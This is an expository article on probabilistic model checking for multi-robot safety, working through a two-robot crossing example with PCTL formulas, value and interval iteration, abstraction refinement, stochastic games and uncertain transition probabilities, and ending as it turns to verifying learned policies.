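# Verifying and refining multi-robot controllers until safety probabilities are met

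## How the cycle of checking and refining works

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system is to do something, such as crash, from a mathematical model in which the system moves between states with known probabilities. Engineers can use it to check whether a multi-robot controller stays within a stated limit on risk. If the computed risk is too high, they look for the cause, change the model or the controller, and compute the risk again. They repeat this until the risk is low enough or they have no more changes to try.

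*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the method to the 1980s, before it was used on robots, when computer scientists wanted to prove that randomised algorithms work but found this difficult, especially for programs with several processes running at once. It also describes a newer practice, most visible in robotics, of generating a controller that meets the specification instead of checking an existing one. One example is a long project that put mobile robots into offices and care homes, with a model checker inside the control software that recomputed the robots' plans as their map changed.

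### Two robots at a crossing

A warehouse might have two robots, A and B, whose routes cross at one point. A *state* of this system consists of everything the model tracks, such as where each robot is and whether it has permission to cross. An *action* is something a robot can do in a state, such as waiting at the edge of the crossing, asking by radio for permission to cross, or driving in. Actions can fail, for example because a message gets lost or a wheel slips, so one action can lead to several next states, each with a fixed probability.

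A *policy* is the rule by which a controller chooses an action in each situation. The field has too many names for it. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, a tutorial whose methods the arithmetic below follows, call it an adversary and list strategy and scheduler as synonyms. While the policy is still open, the model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). Each move in an MDP has two halves: the controller picks an action, and then chance picks the next state. Fix the policy and the first half disappears. What remains is a *Markov chain*, in which the next state depends only on the present one, with fixed probabilities. (A policy can also have a memory, for example a rule that B goes first if A went first last time. The result is still a Markov chain, but the memory has to become part of the state.)

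An MDP is enough as long as one controller runs both robots. If B belongs to another company and makes its own choices, the model has two decision-makers and becomes a *stochastic game*, a Markov model in which several players each choose actions.

The last ingredient is a *threshold*, the number that the computed probability has to stay below or reach. For the crossing, the requirement is

P≤0.01 [F collision]

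where P stands for probability and F means "at some time". In words: the probability that A and B collide at some time during the mission is at most 1%. The notation comes from PCTL, short for probabilistic computation tree logic, a widely used formal language for statements of this kind.

### The steps

With these terms the whole procedure fits into a short list.

1. State the requirement as a formula with a threshold.
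2. Model the team: its states, its actions and the probability of each outcome.
3. Compute the probability of the bad event with a probabilistic model checker, a program such as PRISM or Storm.
4. If the figure misses the threshold, find the cause. One crashing path proves little against a limit of 1%, so the evidence is usually a set of crashing paths whose probabilities add up to more than the limit.
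5. Refine the model where it lumps different situations together, or change the policy where it acts badly.
6. Check again, on the whole requirement.
7. Accept the policy if the figure now meets the threshold. If it does not, return to step 4, or give up and change something that no policy can change, such as the brakes or the layout of the aisles.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) has a good example of why step 6 is more than a formality. Gross built almost the same loop for single simulated agents. A large language model writes the numerical weights of a small neural network, which serves as the policy. Storm computes the probability that the policy meets a PCTL requirement. If that probability is too low, the language model receives it with a sample of the network's decisions, for at most five rounds of checking.

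One of the test environments is a taxi on a five-by-five grid. The taxi has to finish two jobs, and until then it must never carry a passenger with fewer than 4 units of fuel in the tank. In one run, the first network met this requirement with probability 1. A separate repair stage then compared the network with a list of optimal actions and raised the share of states in which it acted optimally from 37.9% to 98.4%. But the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0, a failure that the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed. One round of feedback from Storm brought the probability back to 1.

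The cycle can also end without success, and this is a normal outcome. Gross guarantees that Storm has checked the final network, but not that the cycle will find one that meets the requirement before the rounds run out.

### The first check

During one mission, A and B meet at the crossing 20 times. Suppose that the encounters are independent and that each one ends in a collision with probability 0.002. The chance of getting through one encounter is 0.998, and the chance of getting through all twenty is 0.998^20, or about 0.961. The mission risk is therefore

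1 − 0.998^20 = 0.039, or 3.9%.

The policy fails because about one mission in 25 would end in a collision, and the requirement allows only one in 100. To meet the requirement, the risk per encounter would have to fall to roughly 0.0005, a quarter of its current value.

With a success rate of 99.8% per encounter, a collision is more likely than not after 347 encounters, and its probability would climb to 1 if the mission never ended. The formula with F therefore only makes sense if the mission ends or the number of steps is limited. Repetition has the same effect on success in a three-state example from Forejt and colleagues, where a system that succeeds with probability 0.3 at each attempt, and otherwise starts over, eventually succeeds with probability 1.

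This calculation assumes that the encounters are independent. A wet floor or a worn brake would raise the risk at all twenty encounters of the same mission, so raising the probability for one encounter to the twentieth power would no longer give the right answer.

### Where the figure comes from in general

Computing 0.998^20 doesn't require a model checker. This shortcut works because the encounters are identical and independent. For models without these properties, a general method sets up one equation for each state.

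Look inside a single encounter and give it three states. In *edge*, both robots stand at the edge of the crossing and ask for it by radio. Half the time the two requests clash, and the robots stay where they are and ask again. With probability 0.499 one of them gets the crossing and both pass safely, which leads to *clear*. With probability 0.001 a lost message sends both robots in at once, which leads to *collision*. Write x, y and z for the probability of ever reaching a collision from *edge*, *clear* and *collision*. Then

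x = 0.5x + 0.499y + 0.001z
y = 0
z = 1

These are the *reachability equations*. Unless a state's probability is already obvious, it is the average of its successors' probabilities, weighted by how likely each successor is. Substituting y and z gives 0.5x = 0.001, so x = 0.002, the figure that the mission calculation started from.

The value y = 0 has to be set separately, because the state *clear* leads only to itself and the averaging rule would give y = y, which is true for any number. A model checker therefore first searches the graph of states for those from which no path leads to a collision, and sets their probability to 0. The search depends only on which transitions are possible, so it is fast and involves no rounding.

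For the whole mission, the state also has to include a counter of the encounters that are still to come. If r(n) is the risk with n encounters left, then r(0) = 0 and

r(n) = 0.002 + 0.998 × r(n−1).

This gives r(1) = 0.002, r(2) = 0.003996 and eventually r(20) = 0.039, the same 3.9% as before. The 0.002 may now differ between encounters, or depend on the battery or the time of day, as long as the state records what it depends on. However, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each robot can be in four positions, two robots have 16 joint positions, and ten robots have more than a million.

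With models of that size, programs rarely solve the equations directly. They mostly use *value iteration*. It starts with 1 for the collision state and 0 for every other state, and then applies the right-hand sides of the equations again and again. For *edge* the values run

0, 0.001, 0.0015, 0.00175, 0.001875, …

and creep up on 0.002 from below. Each number has a meaning of its own: after n rounds, the value is the probability of a collision within n steps.

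### The best and the worst policy

In an MDP the policy is not yet fixed, so each state has one candidate right-hand side for each action. In every round, value iteration takes the largest of a state's candidates to find Pmax, the highest probability any policy can produce, or the smallest to find Pmin, the lowest.

Forejt and colleagues work through a small example in which a system can attempt a task in two ways. The risky procedure succeeds with probability 0.5 and fails permanently with probability 0.5. The safe one succeeds with probability 0.3, fails permanently with probability 0.1, and returns the system to the start with probability 0.6. For the first two rounds of value iteration, the risky procedure looks better, at 0.5 against 0.3. From the third round on, the values include the chance of succeeding on a later try, so the safe procedure looks better, and the values climb through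 0.6 and 0.66 towards the true Pmax of 0.75. A policy that always chooses the risky procedure succeeds with probability 0.5, which is Pmin.

In the example, the probability of failing for good lies between 0.25 and 0.5, depending on the policy. Suppose the safety limit is 0.3. Some policies meet this limit, since the best one has a failure probability of 0.25, but not all do, since the worst one reaches 0.5. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, call checking whether every policy meets the limit verification, and finding one that does strategy synthesis. Interpreting a result correctly requires knowing which problem was solved. For an upper limit on risk, verification of the open MDP compares the limit with Pmax, while synthesis compares it with Pmin.

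The 3.9% at the crossing is the figure for one fixed policy, so it lies between the Pmin and Pmax of the crossing model and shows only that this policy fails. Pmin for the mission is worth computing before anyone spends a month improving the policy. If Pmin is above 0.01, no policy in this model can pass, and changing the robots or the floor plan would be a better use of the time.

For simple reachability questions like these, the search for the best policy involves only finitely many candidates, because there is always a policy that achieves Pmin without memory or random choices, and another that achieves Pmax. The speed of the search depends on the model's structure as much as on its size. On an ordinary computer of the time, Forejt and colleagues checked a property of a network protocol with 1.46 million states in 118 rounds and about 3.5 seconds. A model of a randomised consensus algorithm,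 with only 166,016 states, took 70,681 rounds and more than six minutes.

Value iteration can stop before its values are accurate, which matters a good deal for safety. It usually stops when the values hardly change from one round to the next, but small changes don't mean that the values are close to correct. In the task example, a rule that stops at changes below 0.001 leaves an error of 0.0015. The problem is worse for the crossing because its probabilities are so small. The same rule would stop at 0.0015 instead of 0.002, a quarter too low, giving a mission risk of 3.0% instead of 3.9%. A tighter tolerance helps (Forejt and colleagues used one millionth in their speed tests), as does using the relative change, but neither gives a guarantee.

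The error also makes a risk look smaller than it is. Until about a decade ago, according to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), standard value iteration in the popular model checkers gave only lower bounds on the true value, with no sound rule for stopping. A lower bound of 0.009 does not show that a risk is below 0.01. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) describes a technique called interval iteration, which adds a second sequence of values that approaches the true value from above and stops when the two sequences are close enough. It takes the midpoint of the two final values as the answer, so the maximum error is known. In the three-state chain, the upper values for *edge* start at 1, 0.501 and 0.2515. The gap to the lower values halves in each round, and after twenty rounds it is under one millionth.

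Before interval iteration, programs have to remove from the model any loops that a policy can follow forever without reaching anything. If A and B may both wait at the edge for as long as they like, for example, the equation for Pmax holds for the value 1 as well as for the right answer, and the upper sequence never comes down. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) describes a method that needs less computation. It runs ordinary value iteration, guesses an upper bound from the result, tests the guess, and tries again if the test fails. The paper also reports that in most case studies up to then, ordinary value iteration had landed within the intended error. The choice of method doesn't change the verdict for a mission risk of 3.9% against a limit of 1%, but it might for a risk of 0.98%.

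If B belongs to somebody else, the problem becomes a game between A and B. In a turn-based stochastic game, each state belongs to one player, and Parker (2023), in *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, gives a value iteration that takes the maximum in one player's states and the minimum in the other's. For collisions, A's states take the minimum and B's take the maximum, so the result is the lowest risk that A can guarantee whatever B does. But robots at a crossing don't take turns. When they decide at the same moment, the game is concurrent, and each round of value iteration has to solve a small table of payoffs at each state, with a row for each of A's actions and a column for each of B's. A's best policy may then have to choose actions at random, because an opponent who knows a fixed rule can exploit it.

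The logic rPATL extends PCTL to such questions by naming the group of players who must enforce the property. In a four-robot example, Parker (2019), *Probabilistic Model Checking for Safety and Performance Guarantees*, asks whether robots 1 and 2 can together complete a task in time with probability at least 0.95, whatever robots 3 and 4 do. This guarantee is strong but often too pessimistic, since another company's robot is not usually trying to cause a crash. When the players' aims differ but do not directly conflict, the model checker can instead look for an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player gains by changing only its own policy.

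### A better model or a better policy

Step 5 of the cycle allows two kinds of repair, correcting the model's estimates or changing the robots, and the final probability doesn't show which was made. For example, suppose the collision probability per encounter was first estimated at 0.002. If better measurements put it at 0.0004, the mission risk drops to 0.8% and the requirement passes, although the robots are exactly as dangerous as before. If the first estimate was right and the engineers slow both robots down until the risk per encounter really is 0.0004, the model checker gives the same 0.8%, but there will be fewer collisions. Anyone who reports a pass should state which repair was made.

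*Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2012) uses R for the requirements, S for the specification of what the engineers build, and D for the assumptions about the surroundings in which it has to work. S and D together must imply R. A new policy changes S, while D changes when there is a new measurement of how often the warehouse radio loses messages, or when the warehouse itself changes, such as when a new metal rack blocks the signal.

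The two repairs also have separate origins, though both come from ordinary model checking, which doesn't use probabilities. As Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, the model checker explores every possible execution of a discrete model and either confirms that all of them satisfy the specification or returns a counterexample, a trace that violates it.

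Large designs have too many possible executions to check, so engineers merge states into a smaller, abstract model. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) describes an automatic way to check and refine this model. The abstract model keeps every real behaviour but may add false ones, so any property proved in it also holds for the real design, but a failure may be spurious. In one example, a traffic light's green and yellow states are merged into a single state, "go", and the property to prove is that the light always turns red again. The property fails in the merged model because one path goes from red to "go" and stays there forever. The real light has no such path, so the program identifies the counterexample as spurious, splits the merged state, and checks again. On a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches, which was too big for the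 tools the researchers had tried before, the program found a subtle error after three refinements.

When a candidate fails in counterexample-guided synthesis, the program replaces the candidate instead of changing its description. In *Counterexample-Driven Synthesis for Probabilistic Program Sketches* (2019), a synthesiser picks one Markov chain from a large family of possible designs and a verifier checks it. If the chain fails, the verifier returns the core part that caused the violation, and the synthesiser can then rule out every other design that contains the same part. *Inductive Synthesis for Probabilistic Programs Reaches New Horizons* (2021) calls the part behind such a counterexample a critical subsystem. For a robot team, each design in the family could be a different policy.

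The distinction between abstraction refinement as a way to improve a model and synthesis as a way to improve a policy is not strict. *Model Repair Revamped* (Češka, Dehnert and colleagues, 2021) uses both techniques to search for designs. In its version of abstraction refinement, the coarse model represents many candidate designs at once, and each refinement divides the set into smaller ones.

Neither repair helps much if the model does not match the robots. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025) provides some evidence that the two can match. It compares a model of five robots with runs of the same system in ROS2, a common software framework for robots, using the same parameters for both. Collisions and congestion that the model checker had predicted occurred in the ROS2 runs, and three configurations that passed the exhaustive check also worked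 there. The runs were simulations, and the check gave yes-or-no answers rather than probabilities, so the comparison supports the model's structure but does not show whether anyone could get a probability like 0.002 right.

### Two meanings of runtime verification

The crossing model relies on estimates made before the robots started work. People use the term *runtime verification* for two quite different activities that take place once the robots are running.

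In monitoring, a program checks the actual run against a property as the run happens. At the crossing, a monitor could read the positions of robots A and B and stop both whenever both are inside the marked square. It doesn't need transition probabilities or a search through possible futures. However, it checks only the run it observes, so although a month without an alarm is encouraging, the monitor doesn't calculate a mission risk to compare with the 1% limit.

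The other approach is to repeat the model checking while the system runs, using a model updated with live data. Calinescu and colleagues argue for this, and Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi pursue the same idea in *Supporting self-adaptation via quantitative verification and sensitivity analysis at run time*, aiming to let a system react to changes with little or no human help. At the crossing, the software would count lost messages, revise the 0.001 in the three-state chain, and recompute the mission risk.

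The worked example of Calinescu and colleagues is a medical-assistance service that analyses patients' data and sends an alarm when the result is bad. One requirement is that an analysis leads to a failed alarm with probability at most 0.005. Instead of running a full check each time, they solve the equations once, in advance, with letters in place of the uncertain numbers. The result is

(1 − y) × 0.12 × x

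where y is the failure rate of the analysis service, x is the failure rate of the alarm service, and 0.12 is the probability that a completed analysis calls for an alarm. With the initial estimates, y = 0.0015 and x = 0.04, the risk is 0.0048 and the requirement just holds. If the observed failure rate of the alarms rises to 0.05, the risk becomes 0.0060 and it no longer does. The system then looks for another alarm service with which the requirement holds again: D has changed, so S has to change too.

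Patients can also press the alarm button themselves, which uses the same alarm service. If one of these alarms fails, the estimate of x goes up, and the updated model may violate the requirement about analyses before any analysis has led to a failed alarm. Calinescu and colleagues call this a predicted violation, as opposed to a detected one, and a monitor for the same requirement would not yet have found it.

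## Writing the safety requirement and modelling the team

The crossing requirement, P≤0.01 [F collision], is incomplete because it does not define a collision, set a mission length or list the positions from which A and B may start. A model checker will still compute a probability, using whatever the modeller assumed for all three.

### From hazard to formula

In hazard analysis, engineers list what could go wrong, typically in sentences such as "A and B may drive into each other at the crossing". To turn such a sentence into a formula, someone must decide which states count as bad, what time period the requirement covers, how much risk is acceptable, and where the robots may start.

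The bad state has to be defined in terms of what the model tracks. If the model records only which square each robot occupies, the closest it can come to describing a collision is "both robots are in the marked square". This also counts near misses, which is usually fine for a safety check. Defining the bad state by a sensor reading is much worse. If "collision" means that A's bumper registers contact, a broken bumper lowers the calculated probability of collision without making the team any safer.

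The formula expresses the horizon as a number of steps. If one step lasts one second, F≤1200 covers a 20-minute mission. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2019) gives a complete example, Pmax≤0.3 [F<5 (win, 1)], which means that the probability of robot 1 reaching a winning state in fewer than five steps is at most 0.3, whatever choices are made in the model.

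A collision threshold of 1% per mission allows a 92% chance of at least one collision a year if the warehouse runs 250 independent missions in that time (1 − 0.99^250). To keep the yearly chance below 10%, the threshold has to be about 0.04% per mission.

PRISM normally reports the value for the model's initial state, which is enough if A and B always start from their docks. If a power cut can leave A halfway down an aisle, the requirement should also cover the restart positions, and the highest risk from any of them has to meet the limit.

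Roboticists also struggle with the notation. Ye and Woodcock (2024), in *RoboCertProb*, point out that translating a robot's state machine for a model checker flattens its structure and adds states, so it is hard to tell which states a formula should refer to. They let engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English, and a program generates the formulas from these requirements.

### One hazard from the safety table to the model checker

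*Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) starts from a manufacturing cell at a UK company where a robot arm and a spot welder work next to a human operator. The cell has only one robot, but the arm, welder and operator all act at once, so the modelling steps are the same as for a team.

Their safety table lists accidents, such as the arm striking the operator, and the situations that can lead to them. In one of these situations, labelled HC, the operator is close to the welding spot while the robot is working and the welder is on. The table's required response is to switch off the welder, stop the robot, and resume only after the operator has left and someone has completed a reset procedure.

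The next step turns HC into a small state machine with inactive, active, mitigated and mishap phases, plus one for a hazard that is present but undetected. *YAP* (Gleirscher, 2020) describes a tool that does much of this conversion. For each hazard, the engineer enters the condition that makes it real, the sensor reading that reveals it, the possible responses, and the probability and severity of a mishap. For HC, the real condition is that the operator stands at the welding spot during welding, and the sensor condition is that the range finder reads "close". Keeping these two conditions separate avoids the broken-bumper problem.

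YAP translates the entries into PRISM's input language, where each command consists of a condition under which an action is possible and the probabilities of its outcomes. In the model of Gleirscher and Calinescu, the operator enters the cell with probability 0.1 despite knowing that the machines are running. The range finder misses the entry with probability 0.05, and an undetected hazard leads to a mishap with probability 0.2. Multiplied together, these give

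0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001,

the risk from this one chain of events each time the operator has an opportunity to walk in.

The safety controller can often respond to the same hazard in several ways, for example by slowing the robot or by stopping it, so the model is an MDP. Each response has scores for how much it disrupts production and annoys the operator, and PRISM searches for a policy that does well on the chosen scores.

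The first checks test whether the hazard can occur in the model and whether the cell can finish a production cycle without the model getting stuck. These checks matter because if HC can never occur in the model, every safety formula about HC passes. The later checks test whether the controller detects the hazard immediately, whether it always deals with the hazard and returns to work, and whether the probability of a mishap stays below a limit.

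The list has no formula requiring that the operator never comes near the live welder. No controller can guarantee that, because it can't control where people walk. As Gleirscher explains, the method uses two weaker properties instead. The controller must respond to every detected hazard, and the probability that a hazard ends in harm must stay below a bound.

Modelling all seven critical events instead of HC alone increases the MDP from 322 to 21,670 states, and the time PRISM needs to find a policy from a fraction of a second to between 37 and 51 seconds. For each policy, Gleirscher and Calinescu report the lowest, mean and highest probability, over the hazardous states, of returning to a safe state without an accident. One policy for the full model has a mean of 0.94 but a lowest value of 0, so at least one hazardous state has no chance of a safe return. The YAP guide uses the average in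 its example of such a check, which would not reveal this.

Policies selected to make the best use of the safety controller did much better, scoring 1 from every hazardous state in six of the seven models. But Gleirscher and Calinescu acknowledge that each policy fixes the operator's choices as well as the controller's, so the result holds only if the operator makes the choices in the policy.

Their paper covers only the model, and *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds a method for testing the program code generated from such a controller. *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot* (Stefanakos, Calinescu and Douthwaite, 2022) uses probabilistic model checking to build a safety controller for a mobile robot in a prototype cell.

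### Formulas that let an unsafe team pass

The team at the crossing, with its mission risk of 3.9%, should fail a limit of 1%. It's surprisingly easy to write a formula that it passes. Let *safe* mean that no collision is happening at the moment. Then

P≥0.99 [F safe]

looks like a demand for safety, but F only means "at some time". A and B start in different places, so the formula is true with probability 1 before either robot has moved. The right operator is G, for "always":

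P≥0.99 [G≤T safe]

where T is the number of steps in the mission. This is equivalent to P≤0.01 [F≤T collision].

Leaving out T causes a different problem, because "at some time" then means "at some time before the model ends". An engineer might model a single encounter, check P≤0.01 [F collision], and get a pass with a probability of 0.002. But the real mission has 20 encounters, so this result doesn't show that the whole mission meets the limit. Setting T too low has the same effect, which can happen by accident when someone shortens the time step from a second to a tenth of a second without changing T.

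Averages can hide the risk as well. Suppose that a collision ends the mission and costs 100 minutes of downtime, and the requirement is

R{downtime}≤5 [C≤T]

where R stands for an expected cost and C for adding it up over the mission. The expected downtime is 0.039 × 100 = 3.9 minutes, so the team passes. (An average can be a sound substitute if it counts the collisions themselves. The expected number of collisions is never lower than the probability of at least one, so a limit of 0.01 on the expected number also keeps the probability within 0.01.)

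Finally, P≤0.01 [F≤T collision] has a perfect solution in which both robots wait at the edge until the batteries run out. A search for the safest policy may well return it. The requirement needs the task as well:

P≥0.95 [¬collision U≤T delivered]

where ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so the robots must deliver their loads by step T without colliding first. The same policy has to meet both this formula and the collision limit. Two separate searches can return one policy that is safe and another that delivers, which is no help to anyone.

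An unsafe team can pass verification, even with correct formulas, if the model leaves out the source of the danger. Ye and Woodcock note that PRISM makes a closed-world assumption, meaning that nothing outside the model can affect it. If people sometimes push trolleys through the crossing, the model has to include the trolleys, or the result will apply only to a warehouse where nobody does this.

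### Why several robots make the model large

If one robot has k states, N robots together have up to k^N, because any state of one can occur with any state of the others. For robots with 100 possible positions each:

- two robots have 100^2 = 10,000 joint states
- five robots have 100^5 = 10 billion
- seven robots have 100^7 = 100 trillion.

Value iteration keeps at least one number per state. At eight bytes each, that is 80 kilobytes for two robots, 80 gigabytes for five and 800 terabytes for seven. Ruling out states in which two robots share a position removes only about a fifth of the states for seven robots. The number of joint actions also grows with the team. If each robot has five actions, seven robots have 78,125 joint actions. Adding batteries, loads or radio messages would make the model larger still.

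Several methods make the model smaller, and all of them discard something. The table gives the number of states for seven robots with 100 positions each.

| Approach | States | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Full joint model | 10^14 | Nothing |
| Ten zones instead of 100 positions | 10^7 | Where a robot is within its zone |
| Each pair of robots separately | 21 models of 10,000 | Effects that involve three or more robots |
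| Planning in sequence, with nine tasks | 358,400 | Any contact between robots |
| Counting identical robots | 2.4 × 10^10 | Which robot is which |
| Swarm abstraction | Up to about 10^30, for any number of robots | How many robots are in each position |

**Coarser maps.** Gleirscher and Calinescu reduce the cell to four locations, such as "at the table" and "at the welding spot". That works because their hazards depend on which area a person is in. It would work less well at the crossing, where two robots in the same ten-metre zone may be touching or well apart. Counting every shared zone as a collision avoids underestimating the risk, but may greatly overestimate it. If a check fails because a zone is too coarse, engineers can split that zone again. The studies of a nuclear plant and a warehouse described later also rely on abstract models.

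**Robots or pairs separately.** If the collision probabilities of the 21 pairs add up to at most 1%, the team's collision probability is also at most 1%, because the probability that at least one pair collides cannot exceed the sum. Split equally, this allows each pair about 0.048%. Each pair's probability must account for the effects of the other five robots. If C blocks an aisle and forces A onto B's route, a model containing only A and B leaves out this risk. Pairwise checks can also be used for learned policies, as a later drone example shows.

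Checking each robot separately takes even less computation. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) presents ULTIMATE, a tool that links several models by passing the result of one to another. In the paper's fleet example, each robot has its own MDP, which gives its best chance of completing its mission. These chances then go into a model of a human supervisor who frees robots that get stuck. The check takes 0.03 seconds, but the robots have independent missions and cannot run into each other.

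**Planning in sequence.** *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty* (Faruq, Lacerda and colleagues, 2018) presents STAPU, a method that plans for the robots in a fixed order, so the number of states in the model is the sum of the robots' state counts rather than their product. The planner begins with the first robot and a record of which tasks are done. Whenever that robot finishes a task, it can start another or hand all the remaining tasks to the next robot. Solving this single model yields the division of tasks and each robot's route, and the robots then carry out their parts at the same time.

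In the experiments, on a map with 30 places, N robots with m tasks need N × 30 × 2^m states when modelled in sequence and 30^N × 2^m in the joint model. For two robots and nine tasks, the computation took 4.4 seconds with the sequential model's 30,720 states and 3,218 seconds with the joint model's 460,800. Each additional task doubles the number of states in both models.

If a robot breaks down, another has to take over its tasks, so the positions of the other robots at that moment matter. STAPU therefore builds a joint model, but only of what the robots do under the policies it has already chosen. It replans from each possible breakdown, starting with the most probable, and the user can stop it at any point and keep the plans made so far.

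STAPU requires that the tasks be independent, that each need only one robot, and that communication be perfect. The resulting policy may not be the best one, although in the experiments it had the same probability of success as the joint model's. For A and B, the most important assumption is that the robots never interact. STAPU can keep each robot out of forbidden places, but it cannot check a collision requirement. It can therefore be used to assign pallets to the robots, but the crossing needs a separate model.

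**Symmetry.** If the robots are interchangeable, the model only needs to include the number of robots in each position. This cuts the number of states by at most a factor of N! for N robots, or 5,040 for seven, which still leaves 24 billion. The method works much better for many robots with few states each. For example, ten robots with four positions have more than a million joint states but only 286 different sets of counts. But the requirement can't refer to a specific robot, and any lasting difference, such as a worn brake on B, breaks the symmetry.

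**Swarms of any size.** In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano don't fix the number of robots. Their abstract model tracks a few named robots exactly and, for the rest, records only which states contain at least one robot. It doesn't count these other robots, so when one leaves a state, the model allows both for the state being empty and for others remaining there.

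Like the merged traffic-light model, this one keeps every real behaviour but adds some that the real swarm cannot produce. If a probability stays within an upper limit in this model, it also does so in every larger swarm, and the program can check the few smaller sizes directly. If the probability exceeds the limit in the model, the real swarm may or may not be within it. Some inconclusive results are unavoidable because the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it in every case.

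In one of their examples, robots drive along a track and should stop between positions 19 and 21. Some have a sensor that can be wrong by up to two positions. When the sensor reads 20 or more, the robot stops and signals the robots without sensors to stop too. At position 18, which is too early to stop, each sensor has a one-in-five chance of reading 20. The chance that at least one of n robots with sensors gives the signal there is 1 − 0.8^n, which is 20% for one robot and 79% for seven. The model with seven sensor robots had 15.7 million states and took about 16 minutes to build and check. The abstract model gave a maximum probability of 1 that a robot without a sensor stops outside that range. This is correct for a swarm that may grow without limit, but of little use for a team of three robots.

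The method also needs robots with few states, because 100 positions give 2^100, or about 10^30, possible sets of occupied positions. For seven warehouse robots, the abstraction could be far larger than the joint model it is meant to replace.

### One planner or several players

An MDP fits only if one planner directs both A and B and knows where they are. If the planner doesn't direct B, a search for the best policy still chooses helpful actions for B, an error that is easy to overlook. The perfect scores for the welding cell had this weakness, which Gleirscher and Calinescu say can be removed by using games.

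At the crossing, a single planner finds an excellent solution in which B waits, A crosses, and then B crosses. In a game where B may do anything, B can block the crossing indefinitely, so the probability of getting across that A can guarantee is 0. Both answers are correct, but neither describes normal operation in a warehouse.

Robots and people should count as opponents if the team can't command them and nobody has reliable figures for how they behave. A log of how often B enters the crossing isn't enough if B's controller reacts to A, because the log records B's behaviour under A's old policy and B may react differently to the new one. Treating B as an opponent covers all of these reactions. If the result is too pessimistic to be useful, the engineers can restrict B with a rule that its owner has agreed to, such as leaving the crossing within ten seconds. The guarantee then depends on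 B following the rule, so someone has to check that it does.

Gleirscher and Calinescu argue that trained operators don't act maliciously, so they give human errors fixed probabilities and leave malicious operators to future work. This is reasonable for a slip such as entering the cell at the wrong time. It is harder to defend for visitors or for workers under time pressure, who may have reasons to bypass a safety barrier. In those cases I would model the person as choosing the worst moment to enter, and keep probabilities for events such as sensor faults, which don't depend on anybody's intentions.

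When the other robot has its own goal, it may be better to look for an equilibrium than to model that robot as an opponent. Calinescu and colleagues do this for two robots that start in opposite corners of a seven-by-seven grid and have to swap places. On each move, a robot has a small probability of drifting to one side. The property adds up the two robots' probabilities of reaching their goals within k moves without a crash, so it includes the task, the hazard and the horizon. But the sum doesn't show whether the result is fair, since a total of 1 could mean that each robot succeeds half the time, or that one always succeeds and the other never does.

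### Where the probabilities come from

All of these models need numbers for their transitions. ULTIMATE accepts averages from logs, values set by the user, and Bayesian estimates, which start from a prior guess and shift as observations come in. The grid example uses a user-set value, a 5% chance that a cell contains an obstacle.

Logs are the best source of data if the robots have already done the same job in the same place, but collisions are so rare that most logs contain none. Simulation can produce as many encounters as time allows, but if the simulated floor has too much grip, even a million runs will give a precise estimate that is wrong.

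The remaining source of probabilities is expert judgement. Gleirscher and Calinescu had no industrial data and describe their probabilities as best guesses. The YAP guide uses the same cell but assumes that the operator enters without permission 20% of the time instead of 10%, and that an undetected hazard leads to a mishap 5% of the time instead of 20%. With the sensor still failing at 5%, the chain of events from earlier has a probability of 0.0005 instead of 0.001. Both sets of numbers are illustrations, but switching between them halves the calculated risk without any change to the machine.

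A confidence interval shows how uncertain this estimate is. If the 0.002 for the crossing came from two collisions in 1,000 simulated encounters, the usual exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.00024 to 0.0072. Over 20 encounters, that gives a mission risk between 0.5% and 13.5%. The 1% limit lies inside this range, so the data don't settle whether the team meets it, although the single figure of 3.9% looked like a clear failure.

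In an interval Markov chain or interval MDP, each transition has a lowest and a highest probability, and the model checker computes the worst result these bounds allow. The probabilities leaving a state must still add up to 1, so each round of value iteration gives the worst successor as much probability as its interval permits, then does the same for the next worst, and gives the best one what is left.

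Take the three-state chain again, and suppose that the probability of going from *edge* to *collision* is at most 0.0036 and that the requests clash with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The worst case gives 0.0036 to *collision* and 0.6 to another attempt, and the remaining 0.3964 goes to *clear*. So

x = 0.6x + 0.0036,

which gives x = 0.009 and a mission risk of 16.5%. If even this worst case were below 1%, the team would pass for every combination of values in the intervals. When the policy is still open, the model checker can look for the one whose worst case is best.

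The calculation can be too pessimistic, because it picks the worst value separately in each state. For example, it may assign a radio one failure rate at the crossing and another in the next aisle, even though the same radio serves the whole warehouse. The calculation can also be too optimistic, because some intervals may not contain the true value. If ten intervals are estimated separately at 95% confidence, the probability that all ten contain their true values is only guaranteed to be at least 50%. Raising the confidence of each interval to 99.5% raises that guarantee to 95%, but makes every interval wider.

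Narrow intervals for the probability of a rare event require a lot of data. To meet the 1% limit over 20 encounters, the risk per encounter must be about 0.0005 or less. Being 95% confident of that takes roughly 6,000 encounters without a collision.

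## Checking a learned policy

So far, the policy at the crossing has been a rule that an engineer could type into PRISM: ask by radio, wait for permission, drive in. A policy learned through *reinforcement learning* is instead a long list of numbers, the weights of a neural network. During training, a program tries out actions in a simulator, collects rewards for good outcomes, and adjusts the weights until the network picks actions that earn a high reward. Penalizing collisions discourages them, but it doesn't ensure that their probability stays below any particular limit.

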